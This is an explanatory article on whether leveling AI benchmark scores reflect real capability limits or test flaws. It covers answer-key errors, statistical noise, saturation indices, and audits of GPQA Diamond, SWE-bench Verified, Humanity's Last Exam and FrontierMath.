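# Has the AI stopped improving, or has the test? Separating benchmark ceilings from real limits in capability

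## What does it mean when scores on an AI benchmark level off?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to measure and compare what AI models can do. Each item has an entry in an answer key, which may be a stored answer or a set of automatic tests, and the score is normally the share of items on which a model's response agrees with the key. David Rein, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, described how benchmark scores usually change over time in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models do very poorly when the benchmark is new. As developers improve the models, scores climb until they reach 100% or level off somewhat lower because the benchmark contains errors.

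GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, has followed that path. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists scores of 35% for Anthropic's Claude 2 (July 2023), 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) and 87% for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). Scores then nearly stopped rising. On September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model from February, still led the *GPQA Diamond* ranking by the testing firm Vals AI with 95.45%, ahead of newer models at 95.20% and 94.70%. The gap between first and third place was about one and a half questions. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, from the rival firm Artificial Analysis, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3% and gives 65% as the accuracy of human experts with PhDs.

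Benchmark scores can level off for several reasons. The models may have reached the limit of their ability, or they may already answer every question that anyone could get right.

### Why a score can stop rising

Scores can level off because of label errors, which are items whose answer key is wrong or that have no single defensible answer. Label errors occur in programming benchmarks as well as in quizzes. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a problem, changes the code, and passes if the code then satisfies a set of hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described an item whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`, although the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that gives the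 function another name fails. Where label errors cause a plateau, strong models from different developers should fail on the same items, often with the same answer, and specialists who recheck those items should agree with the models' answers. Correcting the key should then raise scores without any change to the models.

A task ceiling is a limit on scores that remains even when the answer key has no errors. Suppose every item asks whether it will rain tomorrow in some town, and the best possible forecast is always a 70% chance of rain. A perfect forecaster answers "yes" each time and is right on 70% of days. More skill cannot raise that score, and an auditor would find no errors in the key, which records whether it rained. Models of very different strength and human experts all drift towards the same score, and extra computing time does not improve it.

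The remaining explanation is a limit in the models, which fail items that are sound and can be answered correctly. The best evidence for such a limit is that someone else can do the task. In a test described in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked AI systems to find the step in the instruction manual that first uses each part. The top models scored around 40%, while light experiments suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour. This was one informal test without a firm human baseline, but a bad answer key or an unpredictable task seems unlikely to explain most of the missing 60%.

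A second sign of a model limit is that the model fails more often on harder items. Rein reported this pattern in METR's work, where models did very well on tasks that take people seconds and much worse on tasks that take hours. This sign is weaker than it looks, because it is also harder to write a correct answer key for hard items.

A plateau can have more than one cause. If scores on a benchmark level off at 80%, errors in the answer key might account for 6 of the missing 20 points, and the models' own mistakes for the other 14.

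Sampling noise, the chance variation in a score that comes from using a limited number of items or attempts, can also make models appear to have reached a limit when they haven't. Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA Diamond results with its own runs. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it measured 84.8%, compared with the reported 86.4%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, was 2.6 points. With an error that large, a new model could be two points better than its predecessor and still score the same or lower. If noise is the cause, the ranking of the top models should change from one run to the next, and a much larger set of items should reveal the differences between them.

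Weak elicitation can also make scores level off before a model reaches its real limit. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, compute and repeated attempts. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled the software that models use to work on SWE-bench Verified, the testing environments, and the limits on how much text a model may read and write. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that key models performed significantly better when they were run again, so the earlier scores had partly measured the test set-up. Scores on this kind of plateau rise when the same model gets better tools or a bigger budget.

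### What a wrong key does to the score

The effect of label errors takes one line of algebra:

observed score = (1 − e)·p + e·q

Here *e* is the share of items with a wrong answer key, *p* is the model's accuracy on the correctly keyed items, and *q* is the chance that the model's response matches a wrong key. A task ceiling, if there is one, caps *p*.

Take e = 0.06, which is within the 5–10% that Epoch AI has estimated for SWE-bench Verified, and q = 0.02. A model that gets 90% of the sound items right scores 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.847, or 84.7%. A much better model, with p = 0.99, makes only a tenth as many errors on sound items and scores 93.2%. Someone who sees only the leaderboard will think that failures fell from 15.3% to 6.8%, a little more than half. A perfect model, with p = 1, has an expected score of 94.1%, which is the benchmark's attainable maximum.

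The weaker model, which scores about 85%, loses 9.4 points to real mistakes on sound items and 5.9 to wrong answer keys. The stronger model, at about 93%, loses only 0.94 points to real mistakes but the same 5.9 to wrong keys, which therefore account for about six-sevenths of its failures. As models improve, a growing share of their failures comes from defects in the benchmark.

The term *q* looks negligible in this example, and sometimes it is. On a four-option quiz, a guesser agrees with a wrong key about a quarter of the time, but a model that knows the subject picks the true answer and almost never agrees with the wrong key. On programming benchmarks, *q* can be much larger. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. If models always failed broken tasks, no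 score could exceed 70%, yet the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With e = 0.30, *q* must be at least 0.34 for the top model, even if it solved every sound task.

Subtracting a benchmark's error rate from 100% gives only a rough idea of where scores should stop, partly because faulty tests can either lower or raise scores. Some reject correct work, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Models can also pass faulty tests by using memorized information. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about that parameter from the project's later release notes. Such information can let a model score above the maximum attainable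 without it.

### Why steady progress looks like a slowdown

Even a benchmark with a flawless answer key will show shrinking gains near the top, because a score cannot exceed 100 percent, while the ability behind it has no natural upper limit. Researchers cannot observe this latent ability directly, so they infer it from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

Some curve has to connect the two, and the usual choice is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched-out S. If a model's ability is θ and an item's difficulty is b, the chance of success is

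P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where the e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.718. Far below the item's difficulty this hardly shows, in the middle it shows a great deal, and far above it the curve flattens towards 100% without getting there. A level that a curve approaches and does not pass is an asymptote.

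Suppose, for simplicity, that all items are equally difficult and that ability grows by one unit a year:

| Ability minus difficulty | Score with a perfect key | Gain over the year | Score with e = 0.06, q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | – | 47.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 68.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points | 82.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points | 89.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points | 92.4% |
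| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 points | 93.5% |

Progress in this imaginary case never slows, but the gains in score still drop from 23 points to one because of the percentage scale. The last column runs almost parallel to the second but flattens towards 94.1% instead of 100%, so wrong answer keys mostly change where the curve levels off.

By the same arithmetic, going from 50% to 90% on sound items in the earlier example takes about 2.2 units of ability, and going from 90% to 99% takes about 2.4. The second step is slightly larger, although it looks much smaller on a leaderboard.

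Statisticians call this loss of resolution at the upper end of a measure the ceiling effect. An exam cannot rank the best students if half the class gets full marks, though it may still work well as a pass–fail test. Benchmarks are prone to the same problem because, as Rein pointed out, the tasks in any one of them tend to be somewhat similar in difficulty. A wide range of difficulty stretches the curve out, so some tasks are still informative when the rest have become too easy.

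The logistic curve is an assumption that has to be tested against real models, and a different curve would give different gains. But any curve that maps unlimited ability onto a percentage must eventually flatten. Results on GPQA Diamond fit this pattern. Scores there flattened while the general ability index that Epoch AI estimates for leading models kept rising, at least until June 2026.

### Saturation and stagnation

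When scores on a benchmark level off, the benchmark may have saturated or stagnated, though people often use "saturated" for both. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are still some way below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can come from a weakness that current models share, from noise, from a test too coarse to detect differences between models, or from quirks in the test items, and a new kind of model may end it.

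The second condition is hard to check because good estimates of a benchmark's ceiling are rare. Akhtar and colleagues used the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling and measured how tightly the top five models' scores cluster. On the resulting index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. But this stand-in puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition, so five models tied at 40% can look much like five models tied at 95%. Akhtar and colleagues warn against reading a tie at a low score as a solved task. Distinguishing saturation from stagnation requires an estimate of the highest attainable score that does not depend on the leaderboard.

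Benchmark scores can rise sharply after seeming to level off, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI observed that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the models or the dataset were responsible. It found flawed tests and signs of memorised solutions, and stopped reporting the benchmark. Six weeks later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so 81% was not the highest score a model could get. The jump alone does not show how much came from ability and how much from memory of published solutions. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, so memory of this one dataset is unlikely to explain the whole jump.

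Saturation is a much safer conclusion for GPQA Diamond, which Epoch AI called "clearly saturated" in May 2026. Still, a model that scores 96.3% misses about seven of the 198 questions. Those are the most interesting questions in the set if their answer keys are correct, but if the keys are wrong, the benchmark can't measure any further improvement.

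## Are the top models really tied, or is the test too small to separate them?

In the last GPQA Diamond ranking from Vals AI, three-quarters of a percentage point separated first place from third. The test has 198 questions, so luck alone could easily produce a gap that large. Whether two models are really tied depends on how the gap compares with its standard error.

For a test of n items, each marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score s is

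SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n )

A model that scores 95% on 198 questions therefore has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The gap between two models contains the errors of both scores:

SE(gap) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

The standard error of the gap between first and third place on GPQA Diamond is about 2.2 points, nearly three times the gap itself. By convention, statisticians call a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because equally good models would produce one that large only 5% of the time. Here, the gap would need to be more than four points.

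*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended these standard formulas to AI developers, who often published scores without error bars. The formulas assume that items are independent, but some tests ask many questions about the same passage of text. On DROP, one such reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The formulas are also unreliable on small tests. A model that solves 66 out of 66 tasks gets a standard error of zero, even though it could fail the next one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that the usual error bars tend to be much too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, including many specialised tests now in use.

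A score's margin of error also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population. Claims about ability are nearly always about the wider population, so they have to account for chance in which questions the benchmark includes.

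### Comparing models item by item

The formula for the uncertainty in a gap between two models' scores assumes that the models answered different questions. Usually they answered the same ones, so comparing their answers question by question gives more information than comparing their totals.

Suppose model A scores 94% and model B scores 91% on the same 400 items. The standard error of the gap is 1.86 points, so the 3-point gap is only 1.6 standard errors and counts as a tie. But only the items on which the models disagree help to rank them. Suppose there are 20 of these, and A is right on 16. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would turn up about once in 85 tries. A is very probably better. This method, called a paired comparison, cuts the standard error here from 1.86 points to 1.1.

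The gain depends on how far the models share their mistakes:

SE(paired gap) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r·SE(A)·SE(B) )

where r is the correlation between the two models' item-by-item results. If A and B made unrelated mistakes, r would be zero, they would disagree on about 56 items instead of 20, and pairing would gain nothing. In practice models tend to find the same items hard. Miller describes the reduction as "free", since it needs no extra testing, but it does need the item-level results, and most leaderboards show only totals.

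Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which models complete software tasks by typing commands, removed two tasks for version 4.0 for the same reason. Every model in the latest generation solved them five times out of five, so they raised every model's score without helping to distinguish between models.

In a worked example, Miller calculated that a benchmark needs 969 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, and recommended at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. The arithmetic seems to contain an error, since the stated assumptions give about 730. Near the top of the scale, models disagree on fewer items, which makes a given gap easier to detect, but the gaps are also smaller. To separate two models that score 95% and 96% and disagree on 3% of items, a test would need about 2,350 items, nearly twelve times as many as GPQA Diamond has.

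### The same model scores differently each time

A language model can answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise, and calls the luck of which items are on the test data noise. If a model attempts each item K times and testers average the results, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

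SE² = ( V_items + V_runs / K ) / n

V_items measures how much the model's chance of success differs from item to item, and V_runs measures how much its results vary on the same item. More attempts per item shrink only V_runs. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items. Two attempts per item then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but additional attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

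Prediction noise is large when models work as agents, taking many steps with software tools. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, using two sets of agent software and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. Each of the twelve combinations was run ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even with the randomness setting at zero, because hardware and software introduce small variations of their own. In one pair of runs, the model's text was identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then differed slightly in wording, after which one run searched a single file and failed while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

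Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of noise in these experiments, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each model, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures account only for prediction noise, so they apply to these 500 problems and not to programming in general.

The models in that study were fairly weak, solving between 16% and 64% of the problems, but newer models' scores also vary between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make software run faster, reports three rounds for each of eight agents. The leader, Hy4-Preview, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. It still came first in every round, and the only changes in the ranking were swaps between close neighbours. Noisy scores can give a stable ranking when the models are far enough apart, but those at the top of a flattened leaderboard are too close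 together.

Pairing and averaging work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% need an 11-point gap to count as different in an unpaired, single-run comparison. Pairing alone lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise once the comparison is paired. Running the same test more times could therefore break many apparent ties without adding new questions.

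Published margins of error often leave out data noise. Wang points out that the original Terminal-Bench paper based its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 87.4%, plus or minus 1.8, on 89 tasks. At that score, a single pass through the tasks would have a standard error of 3.5 points, counting both kinds of noise. Repeated attempts reduce this error, but if the leaderboard still leaves out data noise, its margins are too narrow for any claim about terminal work in general.

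### An index of saturation for 60 benchmarks

The study by Akhtar and colleagues applies the standard error of a gap to whole leaderboards. They drew up a list of benchmarks from 61 reports by AI developers and from highly cited papers, kept text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards, and added some to fill gaps in coverage, ending with 60. For each they took the top five scores and calculated

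R = (first score − fifth score) / SE(gap)

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index S is 1 when all five scores are equal, 0.37 when one standard error separates first from fifth, and close to zero when the gap is wide. Values from 0.7 count as "high" and values from 0.9 as "very high". Of the 29 benchmarks at or above 0.7, 14 were "very high".

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% had a high or very high saturation index, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a useful effect. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

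Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were also older, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that age confounds the comparison. They still report lower saturation for expert-written benchmarks of comparable age. This makes expert authorship the most promising of the design choices they examined, though it doesn't prove that expertise is the cause. Age also complicates the finding that benchmarks with documented defects, such as label errors or leaked questions, were more saturated. Those benchmarks were 51.5 months old on average, against 30.9 for the rest, so people have had longer to find their faults.

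### The index shrinks the test

To calculate the index's standard error, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items, n, in the usual formula with its square root, so a benchmark with 400 items is treated as if it had 20. If the scores of 94% and 91% from the earlier example belong to the first- and fifth-place models, S is 0.88, or "high" saturation. With all 400 items counted, S would be 0.07, or "low", even though the two models are still tied under the ordinary unpaired test.

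The study publishes enough detail on five benchmarks to redo the calculation with the full number of items:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Published S | S with all items counted | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
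| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

The index puts LiveCodeBench, a programming test, among the highly saturated benchmarks, yet 2.9 standard errors separate its first and fifth models. That gap is significant even by the threshold of about 2.7, which is stricter than the usual 1.96 because it compares the extremes of a group of five.

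The saturation labels still don't work when every item is counted, though. The scores of five equally good models with unrelated errors would typically spread over about 1.6 standard errors by chance. That gives an S of about 0.07, so a perfect five-way tie would usually be labelled "low" saturation. The cut-offs at 0.7 and 0.9 only make sense with the inflated standard errors.

Akhtar and colleagues made this choice because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want a handful of giant tests to have tiny standard errors and "artificially low" saturation. But a very large test can detect very small differences, so much of what they remove is information about how well the benchmark works. When they used the true n instead, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin, although most of the others moved to a neighbouring one.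 The ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

The study is therefore decent evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weak evidence that about half of them are saturated. Its finding that larger tests saturate less also deserves less weight, because the formula for the saturation index S includes the test size n, and a larger n lowers S even if the scores stay the same.

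### The same index for different causes

Because the index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, even a perfect calculation of S could not distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench has the highest published value in the table, 0.99, at scores of around 79%, while MATH-500 has 0.92 at scores of 98–99%. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that LiveBench has stagnated. In their conference slides, they cite the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as a benchmark where models clustered below the ceiling until a breakthrough separated them.

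The index S is nearly the same for two versions of Terminal-Bench, although the top three models in one ranking fail about an eighth of the tasks and those in the other fail about a third. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ranking of October 1, the top three scores were 87.6%, 87.3% and 85.8%, which gives an S of 0.99. In Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* ranking, the top three scores are 67.2%, 65.2% and 64.1%, which gives an S of 0.98. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists 66 tasks for this version.

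Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, found the same pattern across subjects. Mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks had a high index with scores well below the maximum. Majumdar takes the writing results as a sign that no model could do much better, because good writing depends partly on the reader's taste. That may be right, but inconsistent grading or a weakness shared by current models would produce the same cluster of scores.

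Results on individual tasks can help show whether tied models have reached a test's ceiling. Snorkel AI reports that after repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, no task remains unsolved. If those passes are genuine, each task can be solved by at least one current model, so a tie at 87% is well below the highest attainable score.

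## How much of the remaining error lies in the answer key?

The most direct way to find wrong answers in a key is to have experts rework the items. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller rechecked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used a program to flag suspicious labels, had paid workers review them, and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. A later recheck of MMLU, a multiple-choice quiz on 57 subjects, put its error rate at about 6.5%. Some of those errors were copying mistakes, such as a question whose source gives B as the answer while MMLU lists C. In 2025 Joshua Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up parts of 15 benchmarks and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. Leading models still made mistakes on some of the simplest problems, including primary-school arithmetic, and label errors had made those mistakes hard to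 see.

### From an error rate to an attainable maximum

An audit's result depends on how the auditors settle disagreements. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each wrongly objects to one sound question in ten. At least one of them will object to about 27% of sound questions, but two or more will object to only about 3%.

Estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, depend partly on the rule for settling disagreements between reviewers. The research lab FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis of published literature and concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had wrong or misleading answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's makers then ran their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health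 questions. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18% and noted that counting every single dissent would give a higher figure.

Reviewers' judgments also depend on what they see before they decide. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and had to form a judgment from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before reading the automated analysis. They marked 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher marked 200.

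The share of wrong keys that auditors find in a random sample is an estimate of the error rate *e* for the whole benchmark. For a perfect model, the equation for the observed score reduces to 1 − e·(1 − q), where *q* is again the chance of matching a wrong key. If the auditors find 12 wrong keys in 200 random items, the estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 10.2%. For q = 0.02, the estimated maximum score is 94.1%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 90.0% to 96.6%. A model that scores 91% might therefore be at the ceiling or more than five points below it. Checking 1,000 items, with the same share of wrong keys, would narrow the range to between 92.5% and 95.4%. These ranges account only for sampling error and leave out errors from the reviewers' own mistakes, which can be much larger.

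### Checking only the items that models fail

Rechecking thousands of hard items takes a lot of work, so many auditors start with the ones that models get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, used 73 multiple-choice exam questions. Reviewers checked a question against the original exam materials only when at most one model agreed with the key. They found two wrong keys, both among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. Statistical screening can also flag suspicious items, and in *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty.

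Checking only the items a model fails saves a lot of work, but it doesn't give the overall error rate, and it can only raise the model's score. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong keys. A model fails 50 of the other 940 items and happens to match 15 of the wrong keys, for 95 failures in all. An auditor who checks those 95 will find 45 wrong keys. That is 47% of the failures and 4.5% of the benchmark, while the true error rate is 6%. If the model was right on all 45, correcting those keys raises its score from 90.5% to 95.0%. Its true score is 93.5%, because it still gets credit for 15 wrong answers.

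Models do sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents turn questions into database queries. On several questions, the human annotators had left out the keyword DISTINCT, so their queries counted repeated entries more than once. The agent CHESS wrote correct queries for these questions and failed. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, also left out the keyword on two of them and passed. Of all the agents tested, CHESS gained the most when the key was corrected, and SFT CodeS-15B lost the most.

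Auditors can get around this problem by also checking a random sample of the items that models pass. If models fail a share *f* of the items, the overall error rate is

e = f·e_fail + (1 − f)·e_pass

where e_fail and e_pass are the error rates among failed and passed items.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only the first term. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was the one in the `get_annotation` example, a test that requires unstated details of the code. In other tasks, the tests covered more than the task description did. For example, one description describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three.

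The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 tasks that o3 passes consistently are unlikely to have tests that reject correct work, but some may have tests that accept incomplete work. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark looked nearly saturated.

SWE-bench Verified itself came from an audit. In 2024 three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. Many of the flaws the engineers missed were found only after models became good enough that their remaining failures looked suspicious.

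### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's question selection made it especially prone to wrong keys. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, human reviewers considered a question only if several leading models had failed it, or had done no better than chance if it was multiple choice. A question with a wrong key passes that filter easily. Contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions, and 13,000 passed. If 5% of the submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would have made up 27% of the questions that reached human review.

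In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, rechecked the whole exam. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. One repaired question was about a method in which one AI model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects it. It asked how often the second model accepts when the two are identical. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, but the original key gave less than 100%, which wrongly counted small rounding differences in hardware.

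The 1,143 repairs do not mean 1,143 wrong keys, since some changed only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring. Zhai and colleagues also tested eight models on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections, and gave detailed scores for seven of them:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
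| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The "changed questions" are those whose wording or answer the experts altered. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on them and 10 points on the whole exam, so they must make up about 26% of it. The same calculation gives about 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. About a quarter of the exam's questions therefore had a fault that could affect scores.

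The models' ranking on the whole exam stayed the same after the corrections, because wrong answers in the key had lowered every model's score considerably. But Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, and on the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% of the changed questions right but only about 24% of the others. The changed questions may simply be easier, since a wrong key would have got them past the filter even if they weren't hard. But the repair process also used answers from AI models, and the experts may have leaned towards those answers.

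These results allow a rough estimate of the highest attainable score on the original exam. Claude Opus 4.6 still got credit under the old key for 20% of the changed questions. If a perfect model did about as well on those questions, it would lose around 21 points and score 79%. If it also could not match the key on any of the 689 uncertain questions, the maximum would fall to about 52%. Almost all of that gap comes from questions on which the experts could not reach a verdict.

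The highest score on the Scale Labs leaderboard is 54.8%, but in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Unless the model found leaked answers, most of the uncertain questions must be answerable as they stand. Its score is also close enough to 79% that errors in the answer key could account for most of its failures.

In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, one of the exam's makers, released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a copy of the exam that the center keeps correcting with help from outside experts. Scale Labs describes it as a replacement for when models "begin to hit the noise ceiling" on the original. HLE-Rolling also swaps some easy questions for harder ones, so a model's score on it can't be compared directly with its score on the original. HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, still leaves some room for higher scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored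 68% on it in October 2026, in tests by Artificial Analysis.

### FrontierMath

Label errors have also led researchers to see a limit in the models where there may have been none. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs with funding from OpenAI, is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. In October 2025 no model had scored above 29% in a single run, but Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported that at least one model had at some point solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI estimated that this total would not pass 70% however many times the models were run. It allowed for 10% of the problems being faulty, which seemed cautious because it had originally estimated 7% and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. That left 20% of the problems "likely out of reach for current models".

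The allowance for errors was far too small. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the benchmark, and Epoch AI released a second version in June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

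The audit led to changes in 128 of the 300 problems (43%) in Tiers 1–3, the part of the benchmark that the 2025 analysis covered. The share that no model had solved was also 43%, but the two groups need not be the same, since a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty problem. If up to 43% of the problems were faulty, errors alone could account for the 30% that seemed unreachable, and the argument for a limit in the models fails.

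An earlier recheck of 35 FrontierMath problems found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. The wrong answers alone give an error rate of about 6% (95% confidence interval 2% to 19%). Counting the missing assumptions as separate faults raises the rate to 23% (12% to 39%). The full audit's 42% is above both intervals, so sampling chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The later reviewers must have caught errors that the earlier ones missed, or applied a stricter standard.

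Before the full audit, Epoch AI corrected problems as it noticed them. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 a fault in the grading program turned out to have affected one problem in the hardest tier, which five versions of OpenAI's models had in fact solved. Because that tier has only 50 problems, each such correction adds about two percentage points to a model's score, but only for models strong enough to have found the right answer.

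Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the second version and that the ranking stayed much the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Better models account for part of the rise from 29%, but a model would have been very unlikely to score 87% on the original benchmark, because 128 of its 300 problems were faulty and the model would have had to give the expected answer to most of those too.

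### Scores above the audited maximum

A model can score higher than an audit seems to allow. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, reviewers judged 82 of the 500 tasks flawed, which would limit scores to 83.6% if those tasks were impossible. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, or about 469 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of those 82.

The audit may have been too pessimistic. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model that guesses well might still solve some of them. If a hidden test requires a function with a certain name, a model that knows how Python programmers usually name functions will sometimes choose it. Epoch AI's lower estimate of the benchmark's error rate, 5–10%, would put the maximum score at 90–95%, a range that includes 93.9%.

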